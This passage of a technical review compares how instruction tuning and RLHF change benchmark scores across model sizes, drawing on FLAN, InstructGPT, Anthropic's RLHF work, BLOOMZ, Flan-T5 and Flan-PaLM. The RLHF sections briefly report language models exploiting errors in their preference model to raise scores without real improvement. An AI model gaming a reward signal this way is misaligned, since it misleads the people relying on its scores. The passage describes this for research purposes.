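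The untuned model scored about 11 points above chance on the EleutherAI tests, so its score had room to fall, and the tests used the same GPT-3 prompts before and after tuning. However, three of the test datasets were in the tuning data, and others were of types that the tuning covered, such as sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. The three datasets alone cannot account for the gain, because going from chance to a perfect score on all of them would raise the average over 31 datasets by about 5.6 points, less than the 6.2 observed. But gains on familiar types of task could have hidden losses on unfamiliar ones, the pattern that FLAN's small models showed.

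Wang and colleagues' result is thus strong evidence that a 4.8B decoder-only model can benefit overall from instruction tuning, and somewhat weaker evidence that it keeps its abilities on entirely new kinds of task. A direct test would apply T0's recipe to the 8B LaMDA model, or FLAN's to the 4.8B causal decoder, and compare the tuned and base models on FLAN's held-out task clusters, using GPT-3's prompts for the base models.

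Wang and colleagues did vary one part of the recipe, dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step so that the model relies less on any particular ones. T0's procedure switches off 10%. Tuning without dropout gave clearly lower scores on T0's held-out tasks than tuning with it, by a similar proportion in every combination of architecture and pretraining. Wang and colleagues show the difference in a graph and do not say whether any model fell below its untuned score. Wei and colleagues list no dropout among their tuning settings. If they used none, their models lacked something that helped the BigScience models generalise to new tasks, although their 137B model still gained from tuning.

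## Preference training in 2021 and 2022, a cost to small models and a benefit to large ones

Instruction tuning changes a model's parameters, so a drop in its scores could mean that the training overwrote something. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar dependence on size without changing any parameters. When they put a long prompt in front of coding problems, small models solved fewer of the problems and large models solved more. Many of the same researchers later trained models of these sizes on human preferences, and again small models did worse and large ones did better.

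### A prompt that helped large models and hurt small ones

The prompt was meant to make a base model behave like an assistant. It consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the group had put together any tests.

Askell and colleagues used seven decoder-only models, with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. All seven were pretrained on 400B tokens, whereas FLAN's larger models had seen more text than its smaller ones. For the coding tests, the researchers used versions trained further on Python code. In HumanEval, the model is given the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. The researchers adapted QuixBugs to the same form. On both tests, the prompt clearly lowered the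 scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models.

Their explanation is that the prompt presumably confused the small models. The prompt also presented each problem as a human's request to an assistant, and this change in wording may have contributed. In addition, the models had last trained on pure Python, so thousands of words of English conversation were an unusual way for their input to begin, and the small models may have coped with this less well. Bai and colleagues later mentioned that the prompt included a couple of coding examples, and the large models may have gained simply by making better use of these.

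The effect also depended on the task. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the drop had no clear relation to model size. Reformatting the passages changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

On coding, the prompt lowered the small models' scores without removing their ability, so the scores would recover if the prompt were removed. A lower score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence by itself that a small model has lost knowledge or run out of capacity. Fine-tuning may instead have permanently caused the kind of change that the prompt caused temporarily.

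### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues also used a method they call context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. This saves the space a long prompt takes up in the model's input and the computation needed to process it each time. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would save these too, but it would have a different effect. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list can continue the sequence once it has been started, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

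The method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Suppose $q$ gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each. If $p$ gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. At 70% and 30% it is about 0.08, and if $p$ always gives the first answer, it is about 0.69.

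The loss for context distillation is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The original model reads the prompt followed by the text, and its probabilities for each next token serve as targets. The model in training reads the text alone and learns to match them. The result was nearly as good as the prompt itself. Workers who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

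Bai and colleagues started RLHF from context-distilled models, but they changed the distillation so that the targets for all seven sizes came from the 52B model. They recorded its 50 most probable next tokens at each position and distilled on 350M tokens. The 13M model thus learned to imitate a model 4,000 times its size. Any difference between their RLHF models and the base models includes the effect of this distillation.

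### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with human comparisons of model answers. The main dataset of Bai and colleagues had about 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues asked workers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

These comparisons train the preference model, which reads a prompt with an answer and produces a single number, the score $r$. The scores of two answers $A$ and $B$ determine how likely people are to prefer $A$:

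$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice.

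In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes an answer to a prompt and the preference model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, in limited steps. No human checks the answers at this point, so the language model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the preference model. A KL penalty discourages this by making it costly to move far from the original model. The quantity to maximise is

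$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_0$ is a copy from before this stage. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two closer together.

Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of being preferred. They suspected that they could have left the penalty out. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, twenty times as strong.

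### InstructGPT at three sizes

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, using the same 6B preference model for all three. Human judges preferred the tuned models' answers to those of the base models at every size. They also preferred the 1.3B tuned model to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Judges who had not contributed any training data had much the same preferences.

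To limit the losses on public benchmarks, the researchers added updates on pretraining text. Their full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The first part is the score $r$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus the KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. The second part is larger when the model gives a higher probability to text $x$ from the pretraining data. The coefficient $\gamma$, set to 27.8, weights this second part. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning stage.

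An appendix to the paper has scores for all three sizes. The table shows the zero-shot gain over the base model of the same size, without and with the pretraining updates.

| Test | RLHF, 1.3B | RLHF, 6B | RLHF, 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | With pretraining text, 6B | With pretraining text, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| WSC | +9.6 | +1.9 | −5.7 | +12.5 | −4.8 | −0.9 |
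| RTE | −4.7 | +9.1 | +14.1 | +1.1 | +4.0 | +10.5 |
| SST | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 | +22.0 | +28.5 | +0.2 |
| QuAC | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 | +2.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

The first four tests measure accuracy. The scores for QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP, which consist of questions about passages, measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation. The table leaves out two summarisation tests because the appendix lists identical scores for both, probably by mistake.

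Without pretraining updates, the losses in reading comprehension were largest in the largest model, the reverse of what happened in FLAN. On SQuADv2, the base models scored 52.0, 58.7 and 64.3 in order of size, and the tuned models 45.4, 47.4 and 43.7. On DROP, the base models scored 17.7, 20.0 and 27.5, and the tuned models 14.7, 12.3 and 13.1. Tuned models of all sizes scored about the same on each benchmark, so the 175B model lost the most because it had started highest.

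The tuned models may have scored lower because they answered in full sentences, while these tests favour short answers in the words of the reference. Weak reading ability was probably not the cause. Results with solved examples in the prompt partly support this. The 6B model with pretraining updates lost 11.4 points on SQuADv2 zero-shot, but gained 1.5 when the prompt contained solved examples. The 175B model without pretraining updates still lost 17.8 points with solved examples, so it either did not follow them or had lost more than the ability to answer in the right form.

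Averaging the eight gains gives a rough overall picture, though the tests use different scales.

| Average gain | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, zero-shot | 0.0 | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| RLHF, few-shot | −3.7 | −5.1 | −7.0 |
| With pretraining text, zero-shot | +3.1 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| With pretraining text, few-shot | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

The zero-shot averages for the two smaller models depend heavily on SST, the same sentiment test as SST-2, on which their base versions scored only about 60%. With solved examples, these base models scored 84% and 93%, so most of the gain on SST came from identifying the task. Without SST, plain RLHF lowered the zero-shot averages of the 1.3B and 6B models by about 3 points each, less than the 7.6 points lost by the 175B model. The gain of 1.6 in the last row depends entirely on RTE, which has 277 questions.

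The InstructGPT results do not support a general rule that preference training harms small models' performance more than large ones'. With pretraining updates and solved examples, even the 1.3B model lost almost no performance on average.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the coefficient in the 1.3B model to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the preference model's score fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so a model can stay close to the original on those and still change its behaviour on a reading test. Scores also fell as training continued. When the researchers trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, with pretraining updates, its scores on both tests started above the base model's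 and ended slightly below them.

TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the exception, with results that resemble FLAN's. RLHF with pretraining updates lowered the share of true answers from 31.2% to 29.7% at 1.3B, but raised it from 22.0% to 47.6% at 6B and from 28.4% to 71.2% at 175B. RLHF without those updates raised the 1.3B model's share to 54.6%, so the updates that protected its other scores apparently cancelled its improvement on this test.

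### Anthropic's comparison of seven sizes

Bai and colleagues trained models of all seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, to be both helpful and harmless, without pretraining updates, and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. MMLU, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of multiple-choice exam or science questions. For example, one OpenBookQA question asks what frilled sharks and angler fish are known as because they live far below the surface, and the correct option is "Deep sea animals". The other three benchmarks were LAMBADA, TriviaQA and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

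RLHF lowered the smaller models' average zero-shot scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. In few-shot tests, these two did about as well as their base versions. So the zero-shot gain, like FLAN's on SST-2, more likely came from making existing abilities easier to use than from adding new ones.

Bai and colleagues describe the smaller models' losses as "severe" but show the scores only in graphs and do not quantify any loss or gain in the text. The next size below 13B is 2.7B, so the crossover on the zero-shot average probably lies between the two. FLAN's lay between 8B and 68B. These ranges overlap, but the training and tests were so different that there is little reason to expect a common threshold. Bai and colleagues thought they got their result partly because larger models tend to forget less, and they warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong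 conclusions about large ones.

TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which RLHF did not improve the larger models' zero-shot performance. In FLAN, instruction tuning had produced its largest gain on TriviaQA, mostly because the model learned the expected form of answer. People choosing the better of two replies in a conversation have no reason to prefer a reply that gives only a name. This would explain the difference, but neither group tested it.

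HellaSwag allows a more direct comparison with InstructGPT because both groups used it. Anthropic's 13B and 52B models improved on it zero-shot, whereas plain RLHF lowered the scores of all three InstructGPT models. The benefit for large models therefore depended on how the researchers trained them. The two groups used different prompts, preference data and KL penalty strengths. Before RLHF, OpenAI trained its models on human demonstrations, while Anthropic used context distillation.

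### RLHF and programming

Bai and colleagues also applied the same RLHF to models that had been further trained on Python code. The preference data contained hardly any programming, so any change on HumanEval would be a side effect. RLHF again generally lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of larger ones. They left out the model of about 3B parameters because its training was unstable, so the results lack the size closest to the point where RLHF probably starts to help.

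RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers checked whether the 52B model's gain depended on how they sampled its answers. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for the base and tuned versions and kept the best for each. They also varied the number of attempts from 1 to 100, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The tuned model solved more problems at every number of attempts, even at 100, where variety should help the most.

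The gain was modest, however, and giving the untuned code model the prompt of example conversations improved it slightly more than RLHF did. Since a prompt alone could produce this gain in the 52B model, RLHF need not have taught the model anything about programming.

### Problems with the small models' losses

Nearly all of Anthropic's preference data came from conversations with 52B models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on this data may judge a small model's weaker answers less reliably, which would make the training signal worse for small models. They also found smaller models harder to train stably and had to cut some runs short.

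This mismatch weakens the evidence that small size itself caused the losses. A fair test would collect comparisons between answers from models of each size. Even with the mismatch, training improved models more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one in the judgement of the workers who talked to them, although the models' benchmark scores fell.

The size of the preference model also matters. When the researchers trained each language model with a preference model of its own size, a separate 52B preference model eventually scored the results poorly. Small preference models were also worse at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a 13M preference model, but by only 1.5% in a 52B one. A small language model may therefore turn out worse when trained with an equally small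 preference model than with a large one.

Bai and colleagues also found that listing the options in multiple-choice prompts tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. They warn that scores on some tests therefore appear to jump suddenly as models get larger. The effect on the gain from RLHF is less obvious, because the format was presumably the same before and after training. If this format pushed small base models down to chance, RLHF could hardly lower their scores further on the four multiple-choice benchmarks. Much of the average loss would then have come from the other three. For example, a drop of 14 points on LAMBADA alone would lower an average over seven tests by 2 points.

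The format cannot explain all of the large models' gains, because they also improved on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, where the prompt lists no options. But it may have made the change from loss to gain look sharper than another format would have.

RLHF also concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of answers, so a test with a rigid format may permit only answers that the tuned model would almost never write. Bai and colleagues had this problem when they asked models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to use a gendered word such as "father", which left too little probability on the relevant words to measure bias reliably.

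A test using real answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, had a similar result. The RLHF models were better than the untuned models at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but they gave a lower probability to the text of both. Scores on tests such as LAMBADA, which require predicting exact words in somebody else's text, could fall for the same reason without any loss of understanding. But narrowing by itself would tend to lower scores at every size, so it could explain the difference between sizes only if it hurt small models more.

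### Reward and distance from the starting model

If RLHF lowered small models' benchmark scores, one might suspect that they simply could not learn what the preference model rewarded. Measurements during training suggest otherwise. Bai and colleagues plotted each model's preference score against the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Over much of the training, the points lay close to a straight line:

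$$r \approx r_0 + b\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where $r_0$ is the score at the start and $b$ is the slope.

An example with two answers shows why the score rises with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and the preference model scores the first higher. Moving the probabilities to 70% and 30% raises the average score twice as much as moving them to 60% and 40%, but the KL divergence is about four times as large, at 0.08 instead of 0.02. For small changes, the score rises in proportion to the shift in probability, and the divergence rises in proportion to the square of that shift. Bai and colleagues give the same argument for language models in general. The starting model has not yet learned to score well, so a small change in the right direction improves its score immediately, while the divergence starts at its minimum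 of zero and at first grows slowly.

When models of all sizes trained with the same 52B preference model, larger models started with higher scores, but the slope $b$ was about the same for every size. With invented numbers, if a change in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ raises a small model's score from −1 to 1, the same change would raise a large model's from 1 to 3. If the preference model is right, people should prefer each model's later answers to its earlier ones about 88% of the time. The researchers point out that one could then use a small model's training run to predict how much a larger model would improve.

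Parallel lines would mean that small models gain as much preference-model score as large ones when training moves them the same distance from their starting point. Their drops in benchmark scores would then be a side effect of successful training. This fits the workers' judgements, which rated small models higher after training too, and the similar result for the 1.3B InstructGPT model.

The linear relation may also be evidence about what RLHF changes. Bai and colleagues noticed that the learning curves resemble what happens when a model writes several answers and a preference model picks the best one. That method only selects among answers the model can already give. If RLHF works similarly, a large model would benefit more on benchmarks because it has better answers to select from. A small model would gain less, but this would not explain why it fell below its own base model.

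The evidence for parallel lines has limits, because the small models' curves were less stable and a preference score is only a prediction of what people want. In one experiment, the researchers also scored a language model with a second preference model, trained on different comparisons. The two preference models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Part of the apparent improvement after that point therefore probably came from the language model exploiting errors in the preference model used to train it.

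Two models with equal KL divergence may also change by different amounts on a benchmark, because the researchers measured divergence on answers to the training prompts. A small model could diverge as much as a large one on those answers and still change more on LAMBADA passages. Comparing benchmark scores at equal KL divergence would show whether small models' scores fall more for the same divergence or whether training moved small models further from their starting point.

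## Families of instruction-tuned models compared across sizes, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 and 2023, researchers applied instruction tuning to families of models ranging from 80M to 540B parameters. Many of these models were smaller than the 8B model that got worse in the FLAN experiment, yet most of them improved on held-out tasks. The gain grew with size in some families and shrank in others. In Flan-PaLM, it grew on some tests and shrank on others. These results describe the base models and tuning methods of that time.

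### Gains at the smallest and largest sizes

In April 2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions* introduced Tk-Instruct, a T5 model tuned on 757 tasks. In November, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* introduced BLOOMZ and mT0, versions of the multilingual BLOOM and mT5 families tuned on tasks in 46 languages. In December, *OPT-IML* reported on tuned versions of Meta's OPT models.

Google's Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM date from October 2022. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) list scores for both and for the untuned models, and say they re-tuned Flan-T5 for the comparison. They also tuned their own family, FLAN-MoE, which uses only part of its network for each token.

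Two of the tests in the table recur throughout this period. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters.

| Family | Architecture | Sizes | Tuning tasks | Held-out test | Gain at smallest size | Gain at largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct | encoder-decoder | 80M–11B | 757 | 119 English tasks | – | +31.8 |
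| BLOOMZ | decoder-only | 560M–176B | 71 | inference, coreference, sentence completion | positive | larger |
| mT0 | encoder-decoder | up to 13B | 71 | as for BLOOMZ | – | – |
| OPT-IML | decoder-only | 30B and 175B | about 2,200 | four collections of instruction tasks | positive | positive |
| Flan-T5 | encoder-decoder | 80M–11B | 1,836 | MMLU | +2.0 | +26.5 |
| Flan-T5 | encoder-decoder | 80M–11B | 1,836 | BBH | +2.4 | +16.1 |
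| Flan-PaLM | decoder-only | 8B–540B | 1,836 | MMLU | +25.0 | +2.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | decoder-only | 8B–540B | 1,836 | BBH | +5.6 | +8.8 |
| FLAN-MoE, one version | mixture of experts | 0.3B–17.4B in total | 1,836 | MMLU | +8.8 | +25.4 |

A dash marks a missing comparison. For example, mT0 has no base score because Sutawika and colleagues consider its base model, mT5, unsuitable for testing before fine-tuning. The task counts for BLOOMZ, mT0 and OPT-IML come from a timeline in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which warns that research groups define a task in different ways.

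OPT-IML provides little evidence about small models, because its smaller version has 30B parameters. Iyer and colleagues report significant improvements over the untuned models at both sizes, but acknowledge that OPT-IML trails tuned PaLM and T5 on MMLU and BBH. According to Longpre and colleagues, the 175B version scored 47.1% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt, while the 3B Flan-T5 scored 52.4%.

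### Tk-Instruct and the style of instructions

Tk-Instruct was tested on 119 tasks of types absent from its tuning data. Each prompt contains a definition of the task and two solved examples. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference. At 11B parameters, tuning raised the score from 30.2 to 62.0. But the untuned model had shown little ability that tuning could have reduced, since copying the answer from a solved example would score 28.5.

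The scores of the tuned T5 models rose steadily across the five sizes. The tuned 780M model scored 48.0, almost 18 points more than the untuned 11B model. Tuning must therefore have helped at 780M too, unless the untuned 780M model was far better than the untuned 11B model, which is fourteen times its size.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues also varied the data for the 3B model. Adding tasks kept raising the score, but adding examples stopped helping at 64 per task. With 64 examples each, the 757 tasks total about 48,000 examples, while FLAN took up to 30,000 from each of its roughly 40 datasets. If FLAN's small models had a problem with their data, it may have been too few tasks, whereas the capacity explanation assumes there were too many.

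Gains also depended on how familiar the instructions were. T0 had gained 19.3 points on its own tests, but with Tk-Instruct's longer instructions it scored 32.3, only 2.1 points more than the untuned T5. Conversely, when Sutawika and colleagues used their own prompts, which imitate ordinary conversation, the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct did much worse than an mT0 model of the same size. A model can therefore have an advantage on a held-out task if its tuning data used similar wording.

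### BLOOMZ, a decoder-only family from 560M to 176B

BLOOM is a decoder-only family trained on next-token prediction, so it resembles FLAN's base models more closely than T5 does. Its models were all pretrained on around 350B tokens, which avoids the large differences in pretraining that complicate FLAN's comparison of sizes. Sutawika and colleagues tuned them on another 13B tokens, about as many as were used to tune T0.

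On the held-out tasks, tuning helped even at 560M, and the gain grew considerably with size. The 2022 architecture study had already found a gain in a 4.8B decoder-only model, and BLOOMZ extended this result to much smaller models. However, the untuned models again averaged close to chance, so the tests could hardly have shown tuning making a model worse. Sutawika and colleagues attribute the near-chance scores to zero-shot testing with unoptimised prompts.

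Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) measured much smaller gains for the 7B pair in *Bactrian-X*. Averaged over languages, tuning added 0.2 points on choosing causes and effects, 1.5 on choosing story endings and 2.1 on working out what a pronoun refers to. It added an average of 10.8 points on sentiment classification, a kind of task in the tuning data.

The trend on programming was the opposite of the trend on the held-out tasks. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved before and after tuning, with 1 attempt per problem and with 100 attempts.

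| Size | One attempt | Gain | 100 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 0.8 → 2.2 | +1.4 | 5.9 → 9.0 | +3.1 |
| 1.1B | 2.5 → 2.6 | +0.2 | 9.6 → 11.7 | +2.1 |
| 1.7B | 4.0 → 4.4 | +0.4 | 12.8 → 16.1 | +3.3 |
| 3B | 6.5 → 6.3 | −0.2 | 20.4 → 19.1 | −1.4 |
| 7.1B | 7.7 → 8.1 | +0.3 | 29.5 → 27.5 | −2.0 |
| 176B | 15.5 → 12.1 | −3.5 | 55.5 → 48.4 | −7.0 |

With 100 attempts per problem, tuning helped the three smallest models and hurt the three largest. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so most of these differences could be noise, but the loss at 176B is larger. Anthropic's RLHF had produced the reverse pattern on the same test.

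BLOOMZ's tuning data included programming exercises, so HumanEval was not an entirely new kind of task for it. These exercises may have taught the smallest models to program, which they could barely do before. The large models already wrote working programs, and tuning on mostly one-sentence answers made their output too short. BLOOMZ's solutions had 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's. When Sutawika and colleagues left code out of the tuning data, the 176B model solved only 6.1% of problems at the first attempt.

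Translation and summarisation had a similar problem. As the 7.1B model was tuned, its scores on these tasks rose sharply and then declined, while its scores on tasks with a fixed set of answers kept rising. Forcing the models to write longer answers improved one translation score by 9 points, so the decline came at least partly from short answers. Testing only the final model, as in FLAN, would have missed the early improvement.

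### Opposite trends in Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

Zhou and colleagues report scores on two held-out tests, MMLU and BBH, and on tests of tasks in the tuning data. The latter are four reasoning tests, which are mostly school mathematics problems, and four question-answering tests. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU (held out) | BBH (held out) | Reasoning (in tuning data) | Question answering (in tuning data) |
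|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 80M | +2.0 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| Flan-T5 250M | +9.9 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +13.5 |
| Flan-T5 780M | +19.6 | +7.0 | +10.3 | +28.2 |
| Flan-T5 3B | +25.0 | +12.8 | +19.7 | +35.9 |
| Flan-T5 11B | +26.5 | +16.1 | +24.9 | +33.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | +25.0 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +27.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | +4.5 | +10.1 | +9.1 | +14.9 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | +2.2 | +8.8 | +3.9 | +3.9 |

Every model improved on every test. Flan-PaLM 8B contrasts most directly with FLAN's 8B model, which was also decoder-only and came from the same company.

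Untuned T5 scored between 25% and 27% on MMLU at all five sizes, which is about chance, so the growth in Flan-T5's gain with size comes from the tuned models alone. Untuned PaLM, by contrast, rose from 24.3% at 8B to 55.1% at 62B, while tuned PaLM rose only from 49.3% to 59.6%, so the gain from tuning shrank from 25.0 points to 4.5.

Flan-PaLM's gain shrank with model size even as a share of the base model's errors. The 25-point gain at 8B equals a third of the questions that the base model got wrong, while the gains at 62B and 540B equal 10% and 8%. So the gain did not shrink only because larger models had fewer errors left to correct. A likelier reason is that the 8B model knew many of the answers but couldn't give them in the required form until tuning taught it to.

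MMLU is also a weaker test of new abilities than FLAN's held-out clusters. Its questions are new, but the Flan data include other multiple-choice exam questions, such as those in ARC. BBH's tasks are more unusual, and Flan-PaLM gained less on them at 8B than at 540B.

Small models look better when tested on tasks from the tuning data. The 80M Flan-T5 gained 7.1 points on question answering but only about 2 on each held-out test. The 540B Flan-PaLM gained more on BBH than on either group of trained tasks, because it already did well on the trained tasks before tuning. Zhou and colleagues' overall averages combine both kinds of test. This matters when comparing them with the results for FLAN, whose small models improved on their tuning tasks and got worse only on others.

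### The Flan Collection

The instruction-tuning data for Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM combine FLAN's tasks with those of T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and add reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks. Longpre and colleagues studied what made this collection effective, mostly using the 3B-parameter T5.

The collection mixes zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought prompts, whose answers include the reasoning steps. The 3B model usually did better with the mixture, although Longpre and colleagues had expected practice with one kind of prompt to reduce performance on another, especially in smaller models. When they removed the few-shot prompts from the tuning data, its MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 38.7% in few-shot tests and from 50.3% to 47.3% in zero-shot tests, but its zero-shot scores on reasoning and BBH rose slightly.

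They also tuned the same 3B model on each of the older collections. The untuned scores in the next table come from Zhou and colleagues, who may have tested under slightly different conditions, but the two groups' results for Flan-T5 3B are within about 2 points of each other.

| Tuning data for T5 3B | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| FLAN (2021) | 34.8 | 28.3 |
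| T0's prompt collection, extended | 34.1 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| Flan Collection (2022) | 52.4 | 39.3 |

Tuning a 3B model on FLAN's 2021 data raised MMLU by about 10 points and left BBH nearly unchanged, so training on these tasks does not inevitably harm a model below 8B. Tuning the same model on Super-NaturalInstructions, however, apparently lowered BBH by about 12 points, so whether the model gained or lost could depend on the choice of data. Longpre and colleagues mention Super-NaturalInstructions' distinctive instruction format as a reason for its limited benefits.

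Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, from 8 to the full collection, across five sizes of T5. This comes close to directly testing the idea that many tasks exhaust a small model's capacity. Performance on MMLU kept improving with more tasks in every model except the smallest, at 80M. The 250M model did best with the full collection, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that even more than 1,800 tasks may not have exhausted its capacity. It therefore seems unlikely that about 40 tasks had exhausted the capacity of an 8B model.

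Scores on tasks in the tuning data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline started later and was less steep in larger models. This pattern would be expected if tasks compete for limited capacity. It could also arise because adding tasks reduces each task's share of the training, and small models may need more training on each task.

### Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

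In a dense model such as T5, each layer applies all its parameters to every token it processes. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small gating network selects only one or two of them for each token. The model can therefore store many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Its total size can be many times its active size, the number of parameters it uses for one token.

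This design can help separate two possible reasons why large models gain more from instruction tuning: they have more room to store what they learn, or they do more processing on each token. Extra experts should help if the reason is storage, even when most are idle, but should make little difference if it is processing.

Zhou and colleagues tuned dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The table shows MMLU scores for one version of the mixture-of-experts models, in which the experts select the tokens they process.

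| Operations per token | Dense: total size | Dense: tuned score | Dense: gain | Experts: total size | Experts: tuned score | Experts: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 billion | 80M | 28.7 | +2.0 | 0.3B | 34.1 | +8.8 |
| 0.3 billion | 250M | 35.6 | +9.9 | 1.3B | 42.7 | +17.7 |
| 1.0 billion | 780M | 44.7 | +19.6 | 9.2B | 48.3 | +24.9 |
| 3.6 billion | 3B | 50.3 | +25.0 | 17.4B | 52.1 | +25.4 |

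At equal computation, the mixture-of-experts model gained more in every row, so parameters can increase the gain even if most of them are unused for any given token.

In these tests, tuned mixture-of-experts models performed like dense models larger than their active parameter count but smaller than their total parameter count. The model with 1.3B total parameters scored higher than the dense 250M model but lower than the dense 780M model, and the one with 9.2B scored between the dense 780M and 3B models. A crossover size measured in dense models would not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, whether their size is counted in active or total parameters.

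Zhou and colleagues' headline gains are larger than their gains on MMLU, partly because their untuned mixture-of-experts models scored almost zero on BBH, while untuned T5 scored around 27%. The untuned mixture-of-experts models probably failed to answer in a form the test accepted, since even guessing should have scored above zero. At 3.6 billion operations per token, the mixture-of-experts model and T5 reached nearly the same BBH score after tuning, 40.3% and 40.2%, but the mixture-of-experts model gained 40.3 points and T5 gained 12.8.

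The two types also differed in their pretraining data, so the extra parameters may not account for the whole advantage. Zhou and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models pretrained on the text collected for GLaM, another Google model, whereas T5 was pretrained on a different collection. In the models with 0.3 billion operations per token, adding experts stopped helping beyond a certain number.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on single tasks, without instruction tuning, the mixture-of-experts models generally did worse than dense models that used the same amount of computation. Their advantage after instruction tuning also depended more on having many tuning tasks.

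### Mixtures of instructions in LLaMA-2

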